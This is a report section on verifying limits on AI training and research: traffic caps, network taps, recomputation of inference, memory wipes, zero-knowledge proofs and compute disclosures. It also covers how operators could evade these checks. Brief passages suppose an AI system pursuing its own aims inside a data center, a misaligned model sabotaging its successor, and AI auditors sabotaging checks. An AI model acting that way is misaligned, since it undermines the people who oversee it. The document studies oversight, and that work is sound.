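The simplest method is to stop racks from exchanging enough data to train together. Plan A would do this by removing the fast network between them. According to Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, the cables in this network carry around 400 gigabytes a second, and inspectors could replace them with connections of ordinary internet speed. They could also put a device on each remaining cable to cap its speed. The table shows how long one rack would take to send one set of gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1.

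| Speed of the connection | Time to send one set of gradients |
|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes per second | 3.4 seconds |
| 100 megabytes per second | 3.7 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 15.5 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 155 days |

A training run takes many thousands of steps, so even the second row would make ordinary pre-training hopeless.

The cap has to be high enough to serve customers. Clymer bases his estimate on Google, which had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. A rack of 100 H100-equivalents would therefore average about 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second, and he suggests a cap of 100 kilobytes a second. But a busy rack needs far more than an average one. The 72 chips in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's calculation would need fourteen times his cap.

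Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a traffic threshold of one megabyte a second on a very small cluster, with four chips in two servers. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. They also ran a published training method that cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but it still produced regular bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off their alarm. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the threshold, so inspectors would need to make an exception for it.

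This is the cheapest of the methods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could install simple software monitors in a couple of person-weeks without buying hardware, and traffic totals reveal little about customers or code. But the software runs on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could falsify the readings. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has prototyped a limiter that runs on separate networking processors. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a similar design with the more modest goal of ensuring that training a model ten times larger than today's would cost too much to be worthwhile.

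A cap on traffic between racks would show that they didn't exchange enough data for ordinary pre-training, but not which model they ran. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open how far it would restrain reinforcement learning. Each rack could still train by itself, and a rack of 100 H100s could pass Scher and colleagues' limit in under a year, so the cap can't enforce the strictest limit on its own.

### Recording the traffic

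A network tap goes further by hashing the data itself. It splits the light in a fiber-optic cable so that one copy continues to its destination and the other goes to a small device that computes the hashes. As with weight snapshots, the verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator must produce the matching data on request.

The cost depends on where the taps go. Naci Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on the cables between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent as much as the site, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data center. He assumes those cables carry at most about a hundred times as much data as customers' requests and answers alone, but nobody has published measurements of their actual traffic. Tapping the much busier cables inside the building is harder, and inspectors would probably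 have to phase those taps in. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a November paper on hardware for cryptographic proofs, found no published design for hashing the numbers that chips exchange during training while they are in transit.

Network taps are common in other industries. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic for legal audits. But these taps don't have to resist tampering by a government that owns the building. Amodo and another firm, Ulyssean, have built prototypes for AI clusters only recently.

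Even if a verifier has a complete record of traffic, someone still has to open a sample and check whether it was permitted.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

The verifier reruns a random sample of recorded requests through the model the operator declared and compares each result with the answer that left the building. A match shows that the answer depended only on the request and the declared model. If the rack had used the results of secret training, or anything received from other racks, the two would normally differ.

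The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data center. If n randomly chosen answers all match, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that the share of false answers is no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

A thousand clean checks therefore rule out a share above 0.3 percent, and ten thousand rule out a share above 0.03 percent.

That arithmetic works only if honest answers always match. The rounding differences that complicate the replay of training also affect inference, and they occasionally change a word. Clymer reports that with the prototypes of early 2026, inspectors would have had to accept mismatches in about 1 percent of output. Someone could use that margin to send data out of the building disguised as ordinary answers, and taking more samples would not prevent it.

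Cankaya thinks inspectors can nearly eliminate the margin. His *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inference on Nvidia chips can be repeated bit for bit, without slowing it down, if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. The exception is software in which several processors add to the same number in no fixed order. He demonstrated the replay on a model with 4 billion weights. He estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, could check enough samples from an operator of any size.

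An engineer who commented on Cankaya's wider design objected that exact replay has to work across the entire software system, so any update could break it. Cankaya replied that most inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that developers want this anyway because it makes training more stable. DeepSeek has reported minimal slowdown from such a system, and the AI company Thinking Machines has reported about 5 percent. The engineer accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. The agreement on inference matters more than the remaining disagreement, because a pause needs inspectors to check inference in most data centers.

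### Accounting for the rest of the hardware

Even if every recorded answer is genuine, the chips may have spent only part of their time producing those answers. To apply the same bookkeeping it uses for declared training runs, the verifier reruns a sample of requests, measures how much computation or memory each one takes, and scales the result up to the whole site.

Counting computation works poorly for inference. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and typically use less than half their arithmetic capacity. An honest operator could therefore fail the check by a wide margin unless inspectors allowed for this idle time or made the chips do filler calculations.

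Memory may be easier to account for, because data in a chip's memory takes up space that nothing else can use. The verifier can ask a server for a randomly chosen piece of the data it should be holding, then time the reply. Reading from a server's own memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a slow reply suggests the data was elsewhere. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft of his wider design, Cankaya expects the equipment for this to cost far less than the chips it checks. But he knows of no one who has used timing over a network to tell one server's main memory from another's. Clymer rates the accounting methods as probably practical within a year, with many snags.

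### Wiping memory

An operator training a model has to store it between steps, so inspectors could disrupt training by periodically erasing each rack and letting the operator reload only an approved model. To confirm the erasure, they would fill the memory with random data that can't be compressed, then request randomly chosen pieces of it. If a server returns them all quickly, its memory has no room left for anything else.

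The erasure has to be almost total. A rack with 100 chips of 192 gigabytes each has 19.2 terabytes of memory on its chips, and a small model of one gigabyte would take up only 0.005 percent of that. In Amodo's first test, a complete wipe took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes that inspectors couldn't account for, mostly because of the solid-state drives inside the rack. That much storage could hold about a hundred copies of a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. If the racks had no such drives, a wipe might take about 43 minutes. An operator could probably tolerate one such wipe a day, which would take up 3 percent of the rack's working time, but not one every hour.

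### How good the checks would have to be

After about a week of study, Clymer concluded that the prototypes of early 2026 would barely slow training. He then set out three standards and argued that meeting any one of them would probably make training impractical with current methods.

| Standard | Public results so far |
|---|---|
| Account for more than 95 percent of computation or memory | No robust demonstration |
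| Wipe memory every few minutes | About 24 hours in a first test |
| Reduce the hidden channel below 0.01 percent of output | About 1 percent in the early prototypes; exact replay of a small model since June |

The 95 percent standard follows from his assumption that a country might keep about 5 percent of its chips in secret data centers. Once unexplained work on declared chips falls below that level, the secret sites are the bigger problem. If inspectors could account for hidden chips more completely, as Plan A expects, the standard for declared chips should rise too.

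In a later, more hopeful note, Clymer writes that after more thought and conversations he considers it feasible to develop these measures on short notice, and he expects someone to prototype some of them within months. He thinks memory accounting and recomputation are probably workable, and Cankaya's replay results support him on recomputation. Memory wipes remain furthest from the standard, since even 43 minutes is about ten times too long.

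He estimates that meeting one standard would gain at least a year, because developers would have to invent training methods that work under the new constraints. Governments could use the year to prepare stronger security features on the chips. The estimate doesn't cover a period when AI systems do much of the research, since they might find such methods much sooner.

Very few people are working on this. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, calls them a small group of engineers. About 40 people attended a workshop on treaty verification that the Future of Life Institute initiated (Cankaya, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*). More than 100 attended a broader meeting in May on trustworthy evidence about AI systems (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). A modest amount of money could therefore improve the prototypes fairly quickly, although security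 testing against a hostile government takes time that money can't always shorten.

### From network tap to verdict

Cankaya's draft combines several of these methods into one system for two governments that don't trust each other's chips. The system would be added to existing data centers and use parts already on the market, except perhaps for a few custom circuits. He wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. The example below follows a single customer's request through an American data center that a Chinese agency is checking.

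1. The request enters a group of a few hundred chips through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes all the traffic on the cable without knowing where one request ends and the next begins.
2. The hashes leave through a fiber that a splitter divides between the two sides. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap is sending out nothing else. The operator stores the traffic, along with a list of what each stretch of it contained.
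3. Some time later, the verifier picks hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the data center.
4. The operator enters the matching traffic. The room contains at least three separate computers, one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
5. Each computer confirms that the traffic matches the hashes, reassembles the request and answer, and has the declared model produce the answer again.
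6. Each computer then checks whether the work was inference or training, whether the model was on an approved list, and whether the use was forbidden.
7. The computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, a short verdict leaves the room through another split fiber. When nothing is wrong, it consists of little more than the hashes the verifier asked about.

The computers in the sealed room can use fast commercial chips for the replay even if those chips can't be trusted. A simple device gives the fast chip the request without the recorded answer, so a tampered chip can't copy it. The device then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one itself.

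The two sides must still agree that some parts work as claimed, but those parts are simple enough to inspect. A basic fiber splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and a technician can examine it with a microscope. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account, suggests the name "Glass Perimeter" for this reason and describes the remaining work as mostly engineering and still at an early stage.

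A check can go wrong in three ways. If the operator can't produce traffic that matches the hashes, it fails the check. If the replay gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and both sides investigate.

Cankaya relies on the fact that a government cheating on a treaty wants to stay hidden. It won't cheat if

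chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

Random checks can therefore deter cheating without preventing all of it, but only if false alarms are rare. The designers expect to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one honest piece in 10,000 set off an alarm, a million checks would start 100 investigations daily. Officials would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and a cheat could rely on that. Exact replay should produce few false alarms. The judgment in step 6 about forbidden uses would produce many more, because an AI system would have to read and interpret the material. Cankaya leaves the procedure for settling such alarms to later versions. For a pause on training, inspectors could ignore forbidden uses and check only which model ran, which would remove much of the difficulty.

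The sealed room also puts the operator at risk, since it holds model weights and customers' conversations next to a computer that a rival government built. If the verifier could smuggle out a thousand bits a second, copying a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. But a useful idea for a training method might fit into a few pages, which the verifier could send out in minutes, so operators will worry much more about losing ideas than weights.

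The draft also assumes both sides have already found the data centers, and it leaves full checks on training for later. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models in the meantime. A commenter pointed out that the deterrence argument covers only people who cheat. The risk of being caught might not deter an AI system pursuing its own aims inside an honest operator's data center.

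### A millionfold margin

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Daniel Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether an operator's work is compartmentalized, meaning that it breaks down into small, independent pieces. Each piece must start from the same frozen software and weights, take in only a little data, and use only a little computation. The verifier doesn't have to read the operator's code or see its model. Answering customers naturally meets these conditions, but Reuter and colleagues argue that a frontier training run can't, even with training methods designed to pass the test.

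One of the authors claims that any large training run would exceed the permitted data, computation or both by a factor of at least a million. A generous request of a million tokens is about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much input, and a modern pre-training run uses 30 to 100 trillion tokens. Dividing the run into permitted pieces wouldn't help much, because each piece would need the weights and running averages from the previous one. For a very large current model, these come to 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the permitted 2 megabytes.

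A margin that large could leave room for many mistakes. Even if better compression cut the data a thousandfold, the run would still exceed the limit a thousandfold. But the estimate comes from someone who helped design the test, and it applies to very large runs. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would exceed the input limit only a thousandfold, so the same compression would bring it down to the limit. The test looks much better suited to stopping the next frontier model than small improvements to an existing one.

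### FlashProve

Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed room if operators could produce them fast enough. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it developed with collaborators at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare. The operator first publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights and can then prove, for each answer, that it came from the model with that fingerprint.

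Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary computer checks it in 17 seconds. It also reports that one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, and that the fingerprint takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

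FlashProve takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time to make its proofs as ordinary serving software takes to process the same text. The comparison is with reading a prompt, which takes less time per token than writing an answer (Ticong, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve takes about nine seconds, though the two systems may not have used the same hardware. *Sable* (2026), which describes a rival system, says that FlashProve's proofs are smaller and that they hide the model's weights, unlike Sable's main proof.

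Under a treaty, the operator would prove only the answers that the verifier picked at random, which makes an overhead of 95 times less of an obstacle. To rule out a share of false answers above 0.01 percent, the verifier needs about 30,000 checks with no failures. At nine seconds per proof, three or four H100s could produce that many in a day, and the same few H100s would be enough for a data center with 100,000 chips. Longer conversations would take considerably more computation to prove, and FlashProve can't yet handle more than 1,024 tokens.

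A more serious problem is that the proof covers a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. FlashProve works with whole numbers and always picks the most likely token, while ordinary serving uses rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version at every token. A verifier could allow for small deviations, but experiments on small models suggest this would leave a hidden channel of about 10 percent, a thousand times Clymer's standard. Operators could avoid the problem by serving customers the whole-number version, if it turned out to be fast and good enough.

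Anthropic calls the work intermediate progress and has not announced plans to use it in its own products. The company used Lean, a program for checking mathematics, to confirm that the protocol is sound, but that guarantee does not cover the fast software that checks proofs in practice. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a successor for commercial services. The successor would store about 32 bytes per weight, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size.

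Anthropic suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to confirm that a company serves only approved models. The proofs alone can't establish that, because each one covers a single answer. An operator could attach a valid proof to every answer it sold and still train a new model on the same chips between requests, or on neighboring chips. To rule that out, the verifier would also need taps on every cable and an account of what the chips did the rest of the time.

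## Monitoring progress that needs no large training run

Even if inspectors could confirm that no large training run was under way anywhere, AI companies could still find better training methods, make better data and build better tools around their existing models, because much of that work consists of small experiments. AI systems now help with these experiments through inference, which a limit on training permits. To slow this kind of progress, a verifier has to monitor either everything a company does with its chips or the researchers.

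### How few chips a new method needs

According to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s can perform that many FLOP in under four days. Even the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed would start monitoring only at 16 H100s or 10^22 FLOP, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

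Companies can also improve their data without a large run. A model can write many mathematics problems and solutions, and a program can keep those that pass its checks for later training. Companies also build practice environments for reinforcement learning, which work like video games. These methods work best where checking an answer is easier than finding one, so a shortage of good data in other fields may slow progress, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues. But a company can generate data during a halt and store it until training resumes. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this among the biggest weaknesses of a complete halt.

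Some evidence suggests that AI systems are already speeding up AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed much of the speedup to AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One of Anthropic's founders agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

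Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's filing that at most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The filing doesn't separate the few very large training runs from everything else, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 66 percent a limit on large runs would affect.

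### Software overhang

A rule that delays only large runs lets improvements in methods accumulate unused. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a software overhang and warns that a company could apply all the improvements at once when regulators approve its next run, and that China could steal them or they could spread in the meantime.

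A rough calculation shows how large the burst could be. Suppose a government forbids large runs for two years while research continues, and methods improve threefold a year, the older estimate discussed earlier. The first run after the ban would then match a run nine times its size using the methods from before the ban. If the company's computing power had also doubled every six months, the run itself could be 16 times larger, for a combined increase of 144 times. Without the ban, the company would have made the same gain over several runs, and people could have studied each model before the next one arrived.

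Despite the overhang, the delay keeps the more dangerous model from existing for two years, although the company then ends up roughly where it would have been anyway. The world does lose the intermediate models that might have given warning. That loss is serious if alignment researchers need those models to learn from, but much less so if they can use the time well without them.

A halt to large training runs would leave Chinese developers fewer new American models to follow, but it would not keep methods secret. ChinaTalk lists spies, blog posts and San Francisco house parties among the ways that methods spread. But a stolen method is less useful to a developer with few chips, and the leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals.

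### Whether small experiments carry over to large runs

The arithmetic above also assumes that a method proven on a small model will work on a large one. Scher notes that people who build frontier models report that many ideas look good in small experiments but scale poorly. Other ideas help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses the example of a mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. With numbers he invented, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25.

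If Davidson's example is typical, researchers confined to small runs would discard some good ideas and keep some bad ones, so the overhang would be smaller than a factor of nine. It would also be harder to measure, because nobody would know how much a method helped until someone tried it on a large run. Regulators would have to guess at the method's effect when deciding whether to approve that run.

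Davidson was asking a related question, whether AI systems could improve AI faster and faster with a fixed number of chips. If they could, a limit on hardware would come too late to prevent it. Many models of this process depend on a ratio,

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

Each improvement brings the next one sooner if r is above 1, while progress continues but slows down if r is below 1. Estimates of r come from years when companies were also increasing the size of their training runs, which made new methods look better than they would have on a fixed number of chips.

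He illustrates the correction with more invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, so the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP, the 2026 methods match what the 2025 methods would do with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5 times. He considers the difference small. When the gains are converted into growth rates, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, which would change the answer only if the uncorrected estimate were between 1 and about 1.3. Since the real numbers are secret, he asks companies to publish them.

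Scale dependence does make some research much easier for a verifier to notice, because a researcher who has to confirm an idea at 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP needs far more than eight chips. A rule that covers medium-sized experiments would therefore slow research more than a rule that covers only the final run, but inspectors would have many more jobs to check.

### Compute allocation disclosures

Lifland's remedy is a verified compute allocation disclosure, an audited report of how much of a company's computing power goes to each kind of work. He thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs one. Without it, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. It could even evade rules about safeguards by turning the safeguards off on those chips.

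Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure in four steps.

1. **Log the work.** The company records every job its chips perform, with the type of chip and the hours used. A research job also gets the name of its owner, its code and data, and links to any AI agent that started it or that it started. An inference job gets the customer or employee account, the model, the number of tokens and a note of whether the output will feed into training. The company attaches the conversation itself unless it has promised the customer not to keep it.
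2. **Classify it.** The company converts the hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and employees then sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and the company estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.
3. **Publish the shares.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company reports the totals, its method, the likely error and any discrepancy that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 projects from the non-capability category, drawn at random so that larger projects are more likely to appear.
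4. **Audit the report.** An outside auditor checks it.

In their example of a company under no limits, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research and 19 percent to serving customers. Another 2 percent both serves customers and produces training data, which apparently brings the capability total to 66 percent. Filters against misuse take 4 percent, research with little effect on capabilities takes another 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle.

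The random sample takes little work and is a fairly strong check. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless projects were really capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only a fiftieth were, the chance would be about 45 percent. Both figures assume that a reader would recognize a capability project from the company's own description of it.

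Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety framework that California's Senate Bill 53 already requires. They want to move them as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel with real liability. An honest chief executive who might be punished for a false figure would have good reason to check what staff were doing.

They don't think the basic version would work in a real slowdown, because a company whose competitive position depended on the figure would be under heavy pressure to improve it. They worry most about research on outside computers and capability research that the company labels as something else, both of which can distort the figures without an outright lie. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure.

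If the 6 percent error is a share of total compute, a company that reports using 20 percent for capability research might be using 26 percent, which would weaken a limit on research without making it useless. But the same error could hide a large training run. Six percent of a million H100s is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than ten times the estimated training compute of GPT-5. The disclosures therefore can't prove that a company did no large run, and a verifier would still need the workload checks described earlier, such as network taps.

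AI Futures Project considers embedded auditors sufficient within the United States, backed by whistleblower protections and the threat of government penalties. Between rival governments, it would also want verification hardware.

### Capability research or safety research

All of this depends on sorting research into two categories that overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Research into why models fail at long tasks can prevent accidents, and engineers can also use it to find what to fix. The company knows much better than the auditor which use it intends, and it may intend both.

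Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the boundary has many edge cases, but they argue that its exact position matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with the compute left outside it. This strict definition would make alignment research harder, because some of the most practical experiments would compete with product development for the same limited share of compute. A looser definition would protect those experiments but make it easier for companies to disguise capability work as safety work.

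AI Futures Project suggests relying on publication instead. A company would have to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research and publish the code and results. The auditor would no longer need to judge what each experiment was for. If the company used this compute for capability research, it would fund the work alone, and its competitors would share the benefit.

Under this approach, companies would keep their best models and methods out of any experiment they had to publish, and safety research on outdated systems may be of little use. The proposal would therefore exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design. The share would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it, and rise to perhaps 25 percent if the results were good. Publication also gives everyone, including foreign developers, any capability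 gains, so it is better at removing a company's motive to cheat than at slowing AI progress worldwide.

### Cutting capability research from 66 to 20 percent

With disclosures in place, a government or a group of companies could cap the share that goes to capability research. Dean and Larsen give the example of a cut from 66 percent to 20 percent, with 51 percent then going to customers. This reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. The effect on the pace of research depends on how much researchers need compute, as opposed to ideas and labor. A simple way to represent this is

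pace ∝ (research compute)^α,

where α is 1 if pace rises in proportion to compute and lower if extra compute helps less and less. The calculations that follow are arithmetic on assumed parameters, not forecasts.

| α | Pace falls by a factor of | Time to do a year's worth of research, if total compute stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 16 months |
| 0.5 (the square root) | 1.8 | 22 months |
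| 0.75 | 2.4 | 29 months |
| 1 | 3.3 | 40 months |

Total compute grows, however. If it doubles every six months, the capped company's research compute returns to its old absolute size in about ten months. An uncapped company growing at the same rate would still have 3.3 times as much.

In this model, a company under a fixed 20 percent cap always has the research compute that an uncapped one had ten months earlier, so it never falls more than about ten months behind, however many years the cap lasts and whatever the value of α. To keep research compute from growing, regulators would have to halve the cap every six months, from 20 percent to 10 and then, after a year, to 5, which is smaller than the 6 percent error in the audit.

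The assumed doubling time is realistic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, doubling every seven to eight months. Anthropic's spending on computing rose 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, doubling every six months or slightly longer. Watts and dollars are imperfect measures because newer chips do more computation per watt and per dollar. At OpenAI's rate, the cap would gain about 13 months.

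The model leaves out the help that researchers get from AI. A capped company would have weaker AI systems to do its research, which would slow it further, so the total delay could be longer than ten months. The size of this effect depends on how much of the research AI systems do, which is what people disagree about most.

AI Futures Project proposes a harsher division of compute, with at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. It assumes that the safety research would accidentally add as much to capabilities as another 5 percent of compute. By the same arithmetic, cutting the capabilities share from 66 percent to 10 percent would gain about 16 months. AI Futures Project acknowledges that fixed shares gain most of this time while AI is still relatively weak. It would prefer to gain the time later, when the danger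 is greater and AI systems could do more of the safety research.

A cap might cost companies less than it first appears. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, and it earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from services that cost $2.4 billion to run. Compute moved from research to customers could therefore bring in revenue immediately. The company would worry more about competitors without a cap.

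### Two other ways to limit the pace

A government could restrict which AI systems do AI research instead of how much compute the research uses. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually have access to a model before it helped build its successor, and a misaligned new model would have less chance to sabotage the next one. The rule would barely slow research if AI contributes little to it, so skeptics of runaway progress might accept it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026, posting as elifland and romeo) rate a compute cap as about equally good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Auditors would have to recognize AI research and check that nobody was running a newer model on hidden chips, so this rule also needs the disclosures.

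Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. The limit would apply to better methods as well as larger runs, because both reduce perplexity.

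A limit on pre-training perplexity would miss improvements made after pre-training, as Pachocki himself points out, and reinforcement learning now accounts for many of them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could manipulate the perplexity figure. They would welcome the limit as part of a larger scheme but consider it weaker than the alternatives.

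### Restricting the research itself

A treaty that lasted many years would probably also have to ban some research, because better methods would otherwise weaken its limits. Scher examines how governments could verify such a ban and deliberately leaves open what it should cover. The treaty he starts from mainly targets research that advances frontier capabilities. It might also cover the design of better AI chips and methods that would undermine the monitoring, such as decentralized training. Some related research could continue under supervision.

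He lists 28 measures in four groups.

| Target | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, espionage, interviews, searches at short notice | AI research leaves few physical traces |
| Declared AI developers | Automated review of code, resident auditors, monitored work computers, advance registration of research plans | Staff may do the forbidden work elsewhere |
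| Declared chips | Checking training code for new methods, scanning inference for forbidden research | Hidden chips escape the checks |
| The spread of knowledge | Better security for methods, data and models that can do AI research | Ideas are small and easy to copy |

Interviews are easy to introduce, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff. But a researcher who supports a secret project can lie. The CIA and NSA require their personnel to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these work for screening, so Scher would use a bad result only as a reason to investigate further. Signed statements from several employees that no forbidden research is under way would take little effort to collect, but he expects them to be useless against a highly competent adversary.

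Resident auditors also have a good precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But AI research is harder to monitor than a reactor, which stays in one place, because a researcher can take an idea home and test it on eight rented chips. An auditor also needs enough expertise to notice that a small change in a program is a new training method. AI systems could help by reading far more code than any human auditor, provided that nobody could fool them and that they weren't trying to sabotage the checks themselves.

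Tracking researchers is feasible only while there are few of them and the work depends on them. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number who matter, but the count ranges from thousands, if it includes only the technical staff of frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, so a register of people would be almost worthless. For this reason, he calls secret data centers the hardest problem.

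Even if a secret project goes undetected, inspectors could limit how it uses its discoveries by reviewing the code of every training run on declared chips and rejecting any that uses an unfamiliar method. The project might discover something with a handful of hidden chips, but it could then use the discovery only on its own hardware and not on the large clusters, which are nearly all declared.

A ban would also deter people who don't expect to be caught, since investors would leave and most companies obey the law. Scher guesses that the effort going into frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of effort, it would fall to between 10 and 32 percent of its previous level. Both assumptions are speculative, but together they suggest that even a widely obeyed ban would slow the improvement of methods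 without ending it.

The measures are intrusive. Some researchers might have to work in secured rooms without their own phones, on computers that inspectors monitor, and submit their papers for review before publication. Scher warns that a government could use the same powers against political opponents or against research it disliked. Compute disclosures put most of the burden on a few large companies, so disclosures are much easier to justify for a delay of a year or two.

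### Acting only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that officials and companies first specify which kinds of automated AI research would create severe risks, and at what level. It would not slow anything down yet. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications, making AI research safer or strengthening society's defenses against attacks. The aim would be to avoid sudden leaps every week or day, so AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

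Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote the think tank's proposals in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs, especially if governments regulate badly. They note that AI systems are taking over more research tasks, but that it is less clear that capabilities are improving faster as a result. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. A shortage of data could limit progress, and skill at problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. Pacing would also delay benefits such as new medicines.

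They therefore recommend only preparations that would be worth having even if the danger proved small. The rules should target serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, put no special burden on cautious companies or countries, and create no agency that someone could easily misuse. The largest immediate preparations are prototypes of verification technology and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that would draft the thresholds.

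The Institute for Progress also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, but it opposes a legal requirement to do so. This conflicts with Dean and Larsen's plan, which relies on liability for false reports. Voluntary figures would be good enough for following trends but a poor basis for a cap, because the companies with the most to hide could decline to publish.

Waiting for a threshold works only if someone notices in time that it has been crossed. According to KSL, METR compared Anthropic's August 2026 public risk report with internal data and concluded that the report understated how much development was accelerating. Anthropic then redacted parts of METR's analysis, partly because the details might show others how to speed up their own development. Officials who relied on the public report would have thought they had more time than they did. Placing government staff inside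 the companies, as the think tank proposes, would reduce this problem.

AI Futures Project raises the related worry that companies may have passed a more dangerous milestone by the time everyone agrees that AI can fully automate programming. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now, but they all support trying a moderate version immediately, so that auditors and companies have some practice before a threshold is reached and they have to act.

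## Responding to a violation before it pays off

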